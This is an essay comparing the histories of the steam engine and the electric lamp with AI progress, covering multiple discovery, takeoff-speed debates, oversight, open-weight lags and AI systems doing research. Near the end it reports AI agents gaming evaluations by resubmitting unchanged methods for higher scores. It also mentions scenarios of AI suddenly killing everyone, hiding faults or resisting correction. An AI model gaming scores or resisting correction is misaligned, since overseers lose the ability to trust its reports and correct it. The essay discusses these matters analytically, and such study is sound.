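Most of these inventions needed something that other people had developed for another purpose. Watt needed a machine for boring cannon, the carbon lamp needed a pump from chemical research, and language models split text with a method designed for compressing files. This makes the timing of an invention hard to predict from within its own field. Watt, for example, could not have obtained an accurately bored cylinder by learning more about steam.

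Refinement after the famous step often added more than the step itself. Duty rose about 10.6-fold between Smeaton's engine and the best Cornish engines. On a logarithmic scale, Watt's first engines account for 27 per cent of that rise, his later ones for 16 per cent and the Cornish engineers for 57 per cent. Correcting for the heavier Cornish bushel lowers the Cornish share by about two percentage points. The Transformer may be an exception, since by one estimate it accounts for most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023.

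Credit usually went to the people who made an invention spread, such as Watt and Edison, but not always. Newcomen's engine spread quickly, yet Ferguson writes that people seldom linked it with his name and called it the "fire engine". Someone famous could also get credit for another person's work. According to Lemley, Francis Jenkins built a successful film projector in 1895, but his financial backer stole the prototype and sold it to a theatre chain, which marketed it as the "Edison Vitascope".

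The cases differ most in how inventors shared what they knew. Watt relied on a patent, Cornish mines published their results, General Electric paid researchers and bought foreign patents, and AI companies publish some methods and hide others. Large gains came under all these arrangements, so none was essential. Judging which worked best is much harder, because each applied to a different machine at a different stage. For example, duty rose further in Cornwall than under Watt's patent, but the Cornish engineers started with his condenser.

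### The case for inevitability

When several people make the same invention independently at about the same time, sociologists call it a multiple. The inventors are probably responding to something they share, such as a new material, a recent discovery or a growing demand, so losing any one inventor would probably make little difference.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus, the telephone and the self-exciting dynamo. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their questions in *Convergence*: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

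Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in 1961. He argued that multiples are normal and that single discoveries need a special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) writes that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He adds that this idea was itself a multiple, since Macaulay, Engels and Einstein, among others, had noticed it.

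Most discoveries seem to have only one discoverer. Merton's explanation, which the historian Brooke finds fairly plausible, was that scientists stop looking for a result once someone else announces it, so a discovery credited to one person may be one that others would also have made. Scientists worry so much about being first because they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon.

This is hard to test because Merton could explain away any single discovery in the same way. Better evidence comes from people who could not have heard of the earlier work. The English scientist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and after his death others made them again. Similarly, Davy produced an electric arc without knowing of Petrov's.

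Lemley extends the argument to pioneering inventions, including the telegraph, the aeroplane and the computer. He gives several reasons to expect multiples:

- Many inventors notice the same demand.
- A better or cheaper component, such as a battery, makes the same products practical for everyone at once.
- Inventors who have all reached the twelfth step of a process are likely to take the thirteenth at about the same time.
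- Physical laws limit the number of designs that work.

Lemley's main interest is patent law, which is supposed to reward inventions that other people in the field could not have made. This justification fails if others were about to make most of the important inventions. He suggests that patents might still be useful because they encourage inventors to race one another.

### Problems with counting multiples

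Lemley describes the 148 cases as simultaneous, but Ogburn and Thomas required only that they be independent. One entry, a theorem about hexagons, is dated 1639, 1719–20 and 1820. Another pairs Mendel's 1865 work on heredity with its rediscovery in 1900. Most entries are scientific or mathematical results. Only 13 are in the closing group of practical inventions, such as the sewing machine and the typewriter.

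The list doesn't include the steam engine or the separate condenser. It includes the incandescent lamp, but names Starr and an earlier claim from 1838 rather than Edison and Swan. Starr's lamp blackened too quickly to be useful, so this entry shows only that two parties had the idea of an electric lamp.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, makes a more general objection. A list of multiples shows that they happen, but not how often, because nobody has counted the inventions that were not multiples. Studies that try to count everything find much lower rates than Merton's argument suggests:

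| Evidence | Period | Share with an independent duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 1,947 scientists | 1966 | About 2.5% of projects |
| Protein structures in a shared database | 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Disputes over who invented first, US patents | 1998–2014 | About 0.02% |

In the survey, 1.2 per cent of the scientists said someone had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy doubles this figure, assuming the scientists were, on average, halfway through their projects. The patent figure includes only rivals who applied at nearly the same time, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after seeing an earlier patent.

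Clancy then estimates how long the world would have to wait for a replacement. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that someone else will publish an idea, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 0.97^20, or 54 per cent. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, it falls to 12 per cent. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas already recognised as important, because many more people work on them. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are most at risk of going unpublished for a long time.

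Lemley reports that 90 to 98 per cent of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. The figure need not contradict these low rates. Patent holders can sue only when somebody else is using the invention, so the figure doesn't measure how many patents nobody reinvented.

Lemley also cites the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner for a more sceptical reading. In their 1983 model, each discovery makes a repeat less likely, because the news spreads and other people stop trying. Multiples are then partly a result of slow communication. *Multiples, Poisson distributions, and chance* (Simonton, 1986) compares this model with a simpler one in which people make discoveries at random, whatever others have done. Both models predict the same proportions of discoveries made once, twice, three times and so on, but they predict different numbers of possible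 discoveries that nobody makes.

The argument about inevitability depends on how many possible discoveries were missed, and we cannot learn that from a list of multiples. Suppose successful discoverers are scattered at random, with an average of one for each possible discovery. By the Poisson formula, 37 per cent of possible discoveries would have no discoverer, 37 per cent would have one and 26 per cent would have two or more. Multiples would then make up 42 per cent of the discoveries that people did make. That would look like strong evidence of inevitability, even though more than a third of possible discoveries would never have been made.

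*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), a much larger study of more than 40 million journal articles, supports Merton's main argument. It counts a multiple when two or more papers independently displace the same earlier paper, so that later authors cite the new ones instead. But two papers can displace the same predecessor with different ideas. The osmium and tantalum lamps would count as the same invention by this test, because both competed to replace the carbon filament.

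Scientific communities that lost contact with each other provide another test of inevitability. Clancy describes two such separations. After the First World War began, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the opposing side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subjects that Americans had done little work on. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis, after being stuck on a problem for 20 years, asked a Soviet colleague for help and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Neither separation was complete, so these cases probably understate how far fully isolated groups would diverge.

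### Different answers to the same problem

Whether an invention counts as a multiple, and so how replaceable its inventor seems, depends on how broadly you describe it. Many people made a lamp with a glowing conductor, and both Swan and Edison put carbon in a high vacuum. But the American courts found that only Edison, in 1879, had made a high-vacuum lamp with carbon as thin as thread.

Whether Newcomen had a close rival also depends on how his invention is described. Howes calls Newcomen's engine and Savery's "effectively parallel technologies", because both used atmospheric pressure and both were in use from about 1700 to 1770. By that description, Savery was a close rival who finished first. Ferguson treats the piston engine as a separate invention and says that nobody contested Newcomen's priority. Ferguson's description is more useful to a mine owner, because only Newcomen's engine could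 drain a deep mine.

Rivals often solve the same problem in different ways. Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day as Alexander Graham Bell, but Lemley says Gray's design was different and in some ways better. In May 2017, a month before Google's researchers published the Transformer, a team at Facebook published a translation network that also had no recurrent part. It relied on convolutions, which combine neighbouring words, whereas the Transformer relied on attention. Developers of language models adopted the Transformer's design.

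A broad description can also make an invention look easier than it was. Technics History's *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022) explains that putting a steam engine on a boat did not produce a working steamboat, even though the combination seems obvious. The builder had to design the hull, engine, transmission and paddles or other propulsion to suit one another. Lemley cites a book that discusses eight people who developed a steamboat, but the earliest date that Ogburn and Thomas give for one is 1802, 90 years after Newcomen's engine was at work in 1712.

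Long delays like this may be common. The Roots of Progress collects inventions that seem to have come much later than they could have, such as the bicycle. Brian Potter, quoted in the blog (Roughly) Daily, makes the same point about the maser, the microwave device that led to the laser. Its technical and scientific predecessors had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. If an invention can come decades after its parts exist, their existence does not make it inevitable at any particular time.

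### Did anyone else invent the condenser?

Ferguson says the separate condenser was "neither anticipated nor invented independently by anyone else". Lemley seems to disagree. He cites the historian David Philip Miller, who discusses a very similar patent used against Watt and concludes that others were "experimenting along similar lines to Watt, and independent of him".

Lemley doesn't say whose patent this was, when it was granted or whether it included a separate condenser. "Similar lines" could mean any attempt to save steam. He cites Miller mainly to show that Watt did not invent the steam engine, which Ferguson also says.

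The best-known rival claim to the separate condenser is that of Humphrey Gainsborough, a minister and amateur engineer at Henley-on-Thames. His friends maintained that he had thought of it himself. To show that he anticipated Watt, they would have needed a drawing or an engine from before 1765. A later one could still show that the invention did not depend on Watt, if Gainsborough had not heard of Watt's work.

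The long wait for the condenser suggests that few people were close to inventing it. Newcomen engines had been burning large amounts of coal for 53 years when Watt thought of it. If the chance of somebody inventing it had been 10 per cent each year, the chance of waiting that long would have been 0.9^53, or about 0.4 per cent. With a yearly chance of 2 per cent, it would have been 34 per cent, which is much more plausible. At that rate, if Watt had never worked on the problem, the chance that nobody else invented the condenser in the next 20 years would have been 67 per cent.

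This calculation is crude, because the yearly chance was probably rising. By the 1760s there were more engines to study, and chemists had begun to measure how water boils. Smeaton would have been a good candidate to invent the condenser, but he began his engine tests only after Watt had patented it, so we can't tell from them what he would have found without Watt.

Savery's broad patent weakens Ferguson's argument about Newcomen, because it gave any rival with a piston engine a reason to keep quiet. The absence of a rival claim is not strong evidence that nobody else was working on such an engine. Still, Newcomen is the only person known to have turned Papin's steam cylinder into a working engine.

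Lemley accepts that some inventions have a single inventor, and says these often come from an accident or a mistake. The leak that reportedly led Newcomen to inject water into the cylinder fits this pattern, but Watt's condenser doesn't, because he arrived at it by measuring where the steam went.

The lamp is the best case for inevitability. People were already paying for gas light at home, and by 1878 several inventors were trying to light homes with electricity instead. If Edison had stayed out of the field, Swan would still have had a carbon lamp with a good vacuum, and Lane-Fox would still have described the high resistance it needed. Somebody would probably have combined the two within a few years.

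### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The science writer Ridley calls invention "incremental rather than revolutionary, inevitable rather than idiosyncratic". These are two largely separate claims, that progress comes in small steps and that somebody else would soon have made the same invention. People often support both by arguing that inventors build on other people's work.

The claim about building on others is true of every invention in this history. It also has wider support, since Lemley cites a study of 157 inventions that found them to be largely extensions of existing knowledge. But an invention can build on earlier work and still be a large step, or have no close rival, or both. All the inventions in this table built on earlier ones:

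| | Large step | Smaller step |
|---|---|---|
| Several people made it | Self-exciting dynamo, 1866–7 | Tungsten filament in place of osmium, 1904–6 (a third more light per watt) |
| No confirmed independent inventor | Separate condenser, 1765 (nearly double the best duty) | Smeaton's proportions, 1774 (27 per cent above the best earlier duty measured) |

Watt inherited almost all of his engine, yet he made a large improvement that nobody else is known to have made independently. The self-exciting dynamo was also a large improvement, but losing any one of its inventors would not have delayed it much. Small improvements are not always easy for someone else to make. Smeaton's took years of patient testing, which few of his contemporaries seem to have been willing to do.

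Lemley's account of the aeroplane shows how the claims get mixed up. The Wright brothers knew about George Cayley's basic layout of wings and tail, Otto Lilienthal's gliders and Horatio Phillips's curved wings. Lemley takes this as evidence against the idea of a sole inventor, but he also quotes the historian John Anderson, who says the Wrights' method of controlling the aircraft by twisting its wings was "uniquely their development". The Wrights borrowed most of their aeroplane, but that does not show that someone else was about to invent the part they added.

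Lemley claims that almost all important inventions are simultaneous, but after going through his examples he concludes more cautiously that they generally came from simultaneous invention, gradual development by many people, or both. An invention that developed gradually could therefore count in his favour even if nobody else was close to making it.

Even if someone would eventually have built a piston steam engine, it need not have looked like Newcomen's. Ferguson argues there is no single correct way to build one. Newcomen's design was good for pumping but hard to adapt to turning wheels, and Ferguson thinks it influenced English engineering for several generations. A different inventor might have started with a crank and flywheel, and factories might then have had engines to drive their machines well before the 1780s.

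## What this suggests about how transformative AI could arrive

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. People who expect it disagree about whether it will come gradually, from many companies, or suddenly, from one project. The histories of the steam engine and the lamp partly support both views. But AI differs in an important way, because AI systems have begun to do research themselves, and these histories provide little evidence about how that will matter.

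### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Hanson expects AI to improve as other technologies have, through many contributions, mostly small, from many organizations. Firms copy, buy and sell improvements, so none stays far ahead for long. In one post he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, because he thought AI mainly lacked knowledge. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, illustrates Hanson's view with a chain of inventions from gears to the steam engine and the railway.

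Yudkowsky thinks a few deep insights could put one project far ahead. He expects a sharp break at about the time AI systems can do AI theory, because each improvement would then help the AI find the next. His precedent is human evolution, which left people able to do far more than chimpanzees, though the two share about 95 per cent of their DNA. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* he guesses that in our ancestors "one thing led to another": modelling other minds helped them to model themselves, which made language possible, and language led to politics, which rewarded wit.

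Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, takes a third position. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still transform the economy. Christiano therefore predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the recent rate. Even so, according to Alexander, Christiano gives a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

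Yudkowsky replied that he expects growth to stay at around 5 per cent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He and Christiano differ most about what the world will look like just before AI becomes extremely capable. Christiano expects weaker systems to have already changed it enormously, while Yudkowsky thinks it could still look fairly ordinary.

Continuous progress can also be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which also has a continuous slope.

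### The three views and the historical cases

Hanson's view best fits Cornwall, where many gradual changes roughly quadrupled the best duty Watt had achieved. The 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 also fit his view, since they came from companies and universities in seven countries.

But some single steps were large. Between Smeaton's engine of 1774 and the best Cornish engines of the early 1840s, the best duty doubled about every 20 years on average. Watt's first engines nearly doubled it in one step, equal to about 19 years of average progress. The Transformer may have been an even larger step. So Yudkowsky is right that one idea can matter a great deal.

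His conclusion also requires the project with the idea to stay ahead, but in these cases the idea alone was rarely enough. Watt waited ten years for money and a well-bored cylinder, and his lead afterwards depended heavily on a patent. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

Christiano argues that weaker versions of a technology usually come first and provide nearly as much of the benefit. The cases support the first claim much better than the second. Savery's pump preceded Newcomen's engine by 14 years, and inventors made incandescent lamps for almost 40 years before Edison's carbon lamp. But Savery's pump probably never drained a mine, and hardly anyone wanted a lamp that failed within hours. When a machine has to pass some threshold to be useful at all, its predecessors may have little effect on the economy and give little warning.

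The argument is stronger if it counts rival methods as weaker versions of a new machine. Mines already had horses and hand pumps, and streets already had gas lamps. A new machine had to compete with these on cost, so even a large technical step changed the economy slowly. Von Tunzelmann estimated, for example, that Watt's engine had added only 0.1 per cent to Britain's income by 1800. Smooth economic growth is therefore poor evidence of smooth technical progress.

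In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, Hanson calls AI a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy, and expects it to take decades to have a large effect on growth or employment. Steam was also slow, with about 70 years passing between Newcomen's engine and Watt's engines that turned factory machinery directly.

Slow adoption holds back the technology itself only if engineers have to learn from its use. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on AI forecasts, contrasts *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its laboratory, with *AI as Normal Technology*, in which progress depends on feedback between research and practical use. Engineers improved Cornish engines through this kind of feedback, by learning from machines at work in mines. Edison's laboratory could improve lamps without waiting for customers to wear them out, because it deliberately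 wore them out itself in about a day. If AI research is more like testing lamps, a company could make a lot of progress before the economy showed much sign of it.

Both men in the 2008 debate can cite language models as evidence. The models needed an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson said, but a fairly simple network learned it from text without anyone entering facts by hand. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's position than his own was. He also accepted that companies might reach or pass human ability just by scaling up, without the self-improvement he had thought necessary. In that case, a project could pull ahead by buying more computing power, with no deep insight of its own.

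### Overseeing something with many makers

If many people contribute to transformative AI, a government will have no single inventor to oversee. When several people are close to the same result, stopping one of them does little to prevent it. A government could have controlled the early steam engine through the syndicate that held Savery's patent, but nobody holds a comparable patent on language models.

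The parts can look harmless, too. Linnainmaa was studying rounding errors and Gage was compressing files, and no reviewer would have flagged either project as a step towards powerful AI. A limit on large experiments would also have missed many of them, since about half of the 36 innovations took no more compute than GPT-2. Small experiments can fail to show how much a part will matter in a large model, as happened with the Transformer.

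Gradual progress gives regulators no obvious moment to step in. They can still test the finished machine, as Parliament's committee proposed for steamboat boilers in 1817, but the machine may change afterwards. An inspector who had approved the Watt engine at Wheal Chance would have needed to come back after Trevithick converted it to high pressure. Developers similarly change language models by giving them new tools or more training, so a single test before release is not enough.

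Hanson (2022) points out in *Foom update* that controlling a technology usually depends on its details, so people have generally waited for concrete examples. In the year 1000, nobody could have thought very usefully about how to control cars. The boiler inquiry followed this pattern, beginning only after a fatal explosion.

Waiting is reasonable if early failures are small enough to learn from. If Christiano is right, weaker AI systems will provide such failures, and regulators will have at least a few years to study them. If Yudkowsky is right, the first clear failure may come too late to help. Regulators can't tell in advance who is right, so relying entirely on waiting would be unwise.

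### Concentration and the open-weight lag

Many people contribute methods, but only a few companies can combine them at full scale. Because some gains grow with computing power, the largest developers benefit most from openly published research. The small number of companies makes oversight easier in one respect, since a regulator can watch them or their suppliers.

Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to control. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. One of these companies, Zhipu AI, has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to chips.

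Concentration also makes it more likely that one company will get far ahead. A rough measure of the leaders' advantage is how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, take to match closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as a given open-weight model on an index of many tests.

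| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that got there first | Lag when released | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (American) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, so Kimi's rose from 64 days to 93 in a month. Earlier open-weight models had similar lags at release, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

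Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 tests, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident, so the private figure may be more accurate. As Raschka notes, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

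A short lag does not prove that many developers could reach the frontier alone. Some of the catching up may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Several Chinese laboratories deny relying on it. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies prevent distillation.

The value of a lead depends on how fast the technology is improving. In Cornwall, Woolf adopted Grose's insulation in under two years, while the best duty was rising by about 4 per cent a year, so he lost little by the delay. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the years up to 2023, 93 days of progress reduces it by a factor of 1.3 and 177 days by a factor of about 1.7. These are modest advantages. But if research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount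 to two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace, and the many followers who keep up now might fall behind.

Followers who stay close create a different danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, warns that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. When a closed model finds a weakness in widely used software, people have roughly the length of the lag to fix it before anyone can download a model that can find it too. Mowshowitz wrote this just after US agencies and large technology companies had urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption, and a three-month lag leaves very little time for that. A longer lag would give people more time, but it would also give the leading companies more power over everyone else.

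### AI systems as contributors

Steam engines indirectly helped to make more steam engines. One of Boulton and Watt's first engines blew air into John Wilkinson's furnace, and Wilkinson bored the cylinders for their engines. But people had to think of every improvement to the engine, whereas AI systems can now suggest ideas that experts have missed.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an example from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, and for decades researchers had improved on it only slightly. Many assumed that no method could be much faster, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were also hard.

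An Anthropic employee gave an internal Claude model a problem in the theory of cryptography. The model was supposed to check and improve some constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve the related problem, which led to a method for 3SUM that takes about n^1.9992 steps. The model worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens.

The practical saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, n² is only about 1.7 per cent larger than n^1.9992, and the new method's extra overheads would outweigh that difference. The method is like a lamp that works but that nobody would buy, but it matters because it proves the old assumption wrong.

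The result is also a clear case of cumulative invention. The model started from a matrix method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which used an identity Arnold Schönhage had published the year before. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with other identities and failed. After Anthropic showed them the algorithm, they simplified and strengthened it. They also combined it with other people's earlier proofs to get faster methods for many more problems. Most of those proofs had been written to show that problems were hard.

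Others joined in quickly. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. *Preprocessed 3SUM* (2026), on a related problem, discloses that ChatGPT suggested a general approach and the authors developed the full algorithm themselves.

The necessary parts had been in print for 44 years. Newcomen's engine had existed for only slightly longer when Watt thought of the condenser. If many such overdue ideas exist, AI systems could find a large number of them quickly. Progress might then slow again once they had found the easier ones.

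In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on research closer to AI itself. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared their results and code with each other.

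Twenty-eight experienced researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best of these ideas on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it.

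The agents worked more like Smeaton than like Watt, mostly refining published methods. Smeaton made 130 tests over two years, and the agents made about as many in two days. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals were versions of one approach. Sharing results seems to have helped them, as it helped the Cornish engineers. They achieved 23.3 per cent of the possible improvement when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

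In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. An AI thus improved a stronger AI's behaviour, but not its ability to do research.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on improvements in research ability leading to further improvements. Suppose each one leads on average to k more. If k is 0.5, 100 improvements lead to a total of 200 before the process stops. If k is 0.9, they lead to 1,000. If k stays above 1, the process never stops, and its speed depends on how long each round takes. With k at 1.1, the number of new improvements doubles about every seven rounds. That is about seven years if a round takes a year, as building and testing a large engine might, but about seven weeks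 if a round takes a week. Neither of these studies measures k, and it could fall as the remaining problems get harder.

Both studies also had a reliable way to check the answers. Claude verified the main 3SUM results with Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Chen and colleagues could score the faults automatically. Much of the research needed to make AI safe has no such test. Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI systems could produce convincing safety research with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then trust an unsafe system. Leaking pumps inflated the Leans' duty figures, but engineers could detect this by measuring the water. Nobody yet has an equally direct way to measure whether an advanced AI will behave safely in situations its developers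 have never tried.

### The trouble with chosen successes

The two AI studies describe successes. The 3SUM algorithm came from a wider investigation of open problems, and its account does not report how many attempts failed. One striking result is therefore weak evidence of how often AI systems make discoveries, or how much faster research is going overall.

The same is true of the steam engine and the lamp. They are famous because they worked, and people kept careful records of engines partly because the engines were valuable. We can't tell from their histories how often many small contributions fail to produce anything useful, or how common sudden jumps are among technologies in general. Even two cases picked at random would be too few.

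Engines and lamps improved over decades, which gave people time to adapt, and they had no goals that could conflict with their owners'. We can learn nothing from them about whether an AI system would hide a fault or resist correction.

Different cases could have given a different impression. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and in 1945 the United States used a bomb more than a thousand times as powerful as the largest conventional one. The atomic bomb was also a cumulative invention, built on published research from several countries, but for four years only the United States had it.
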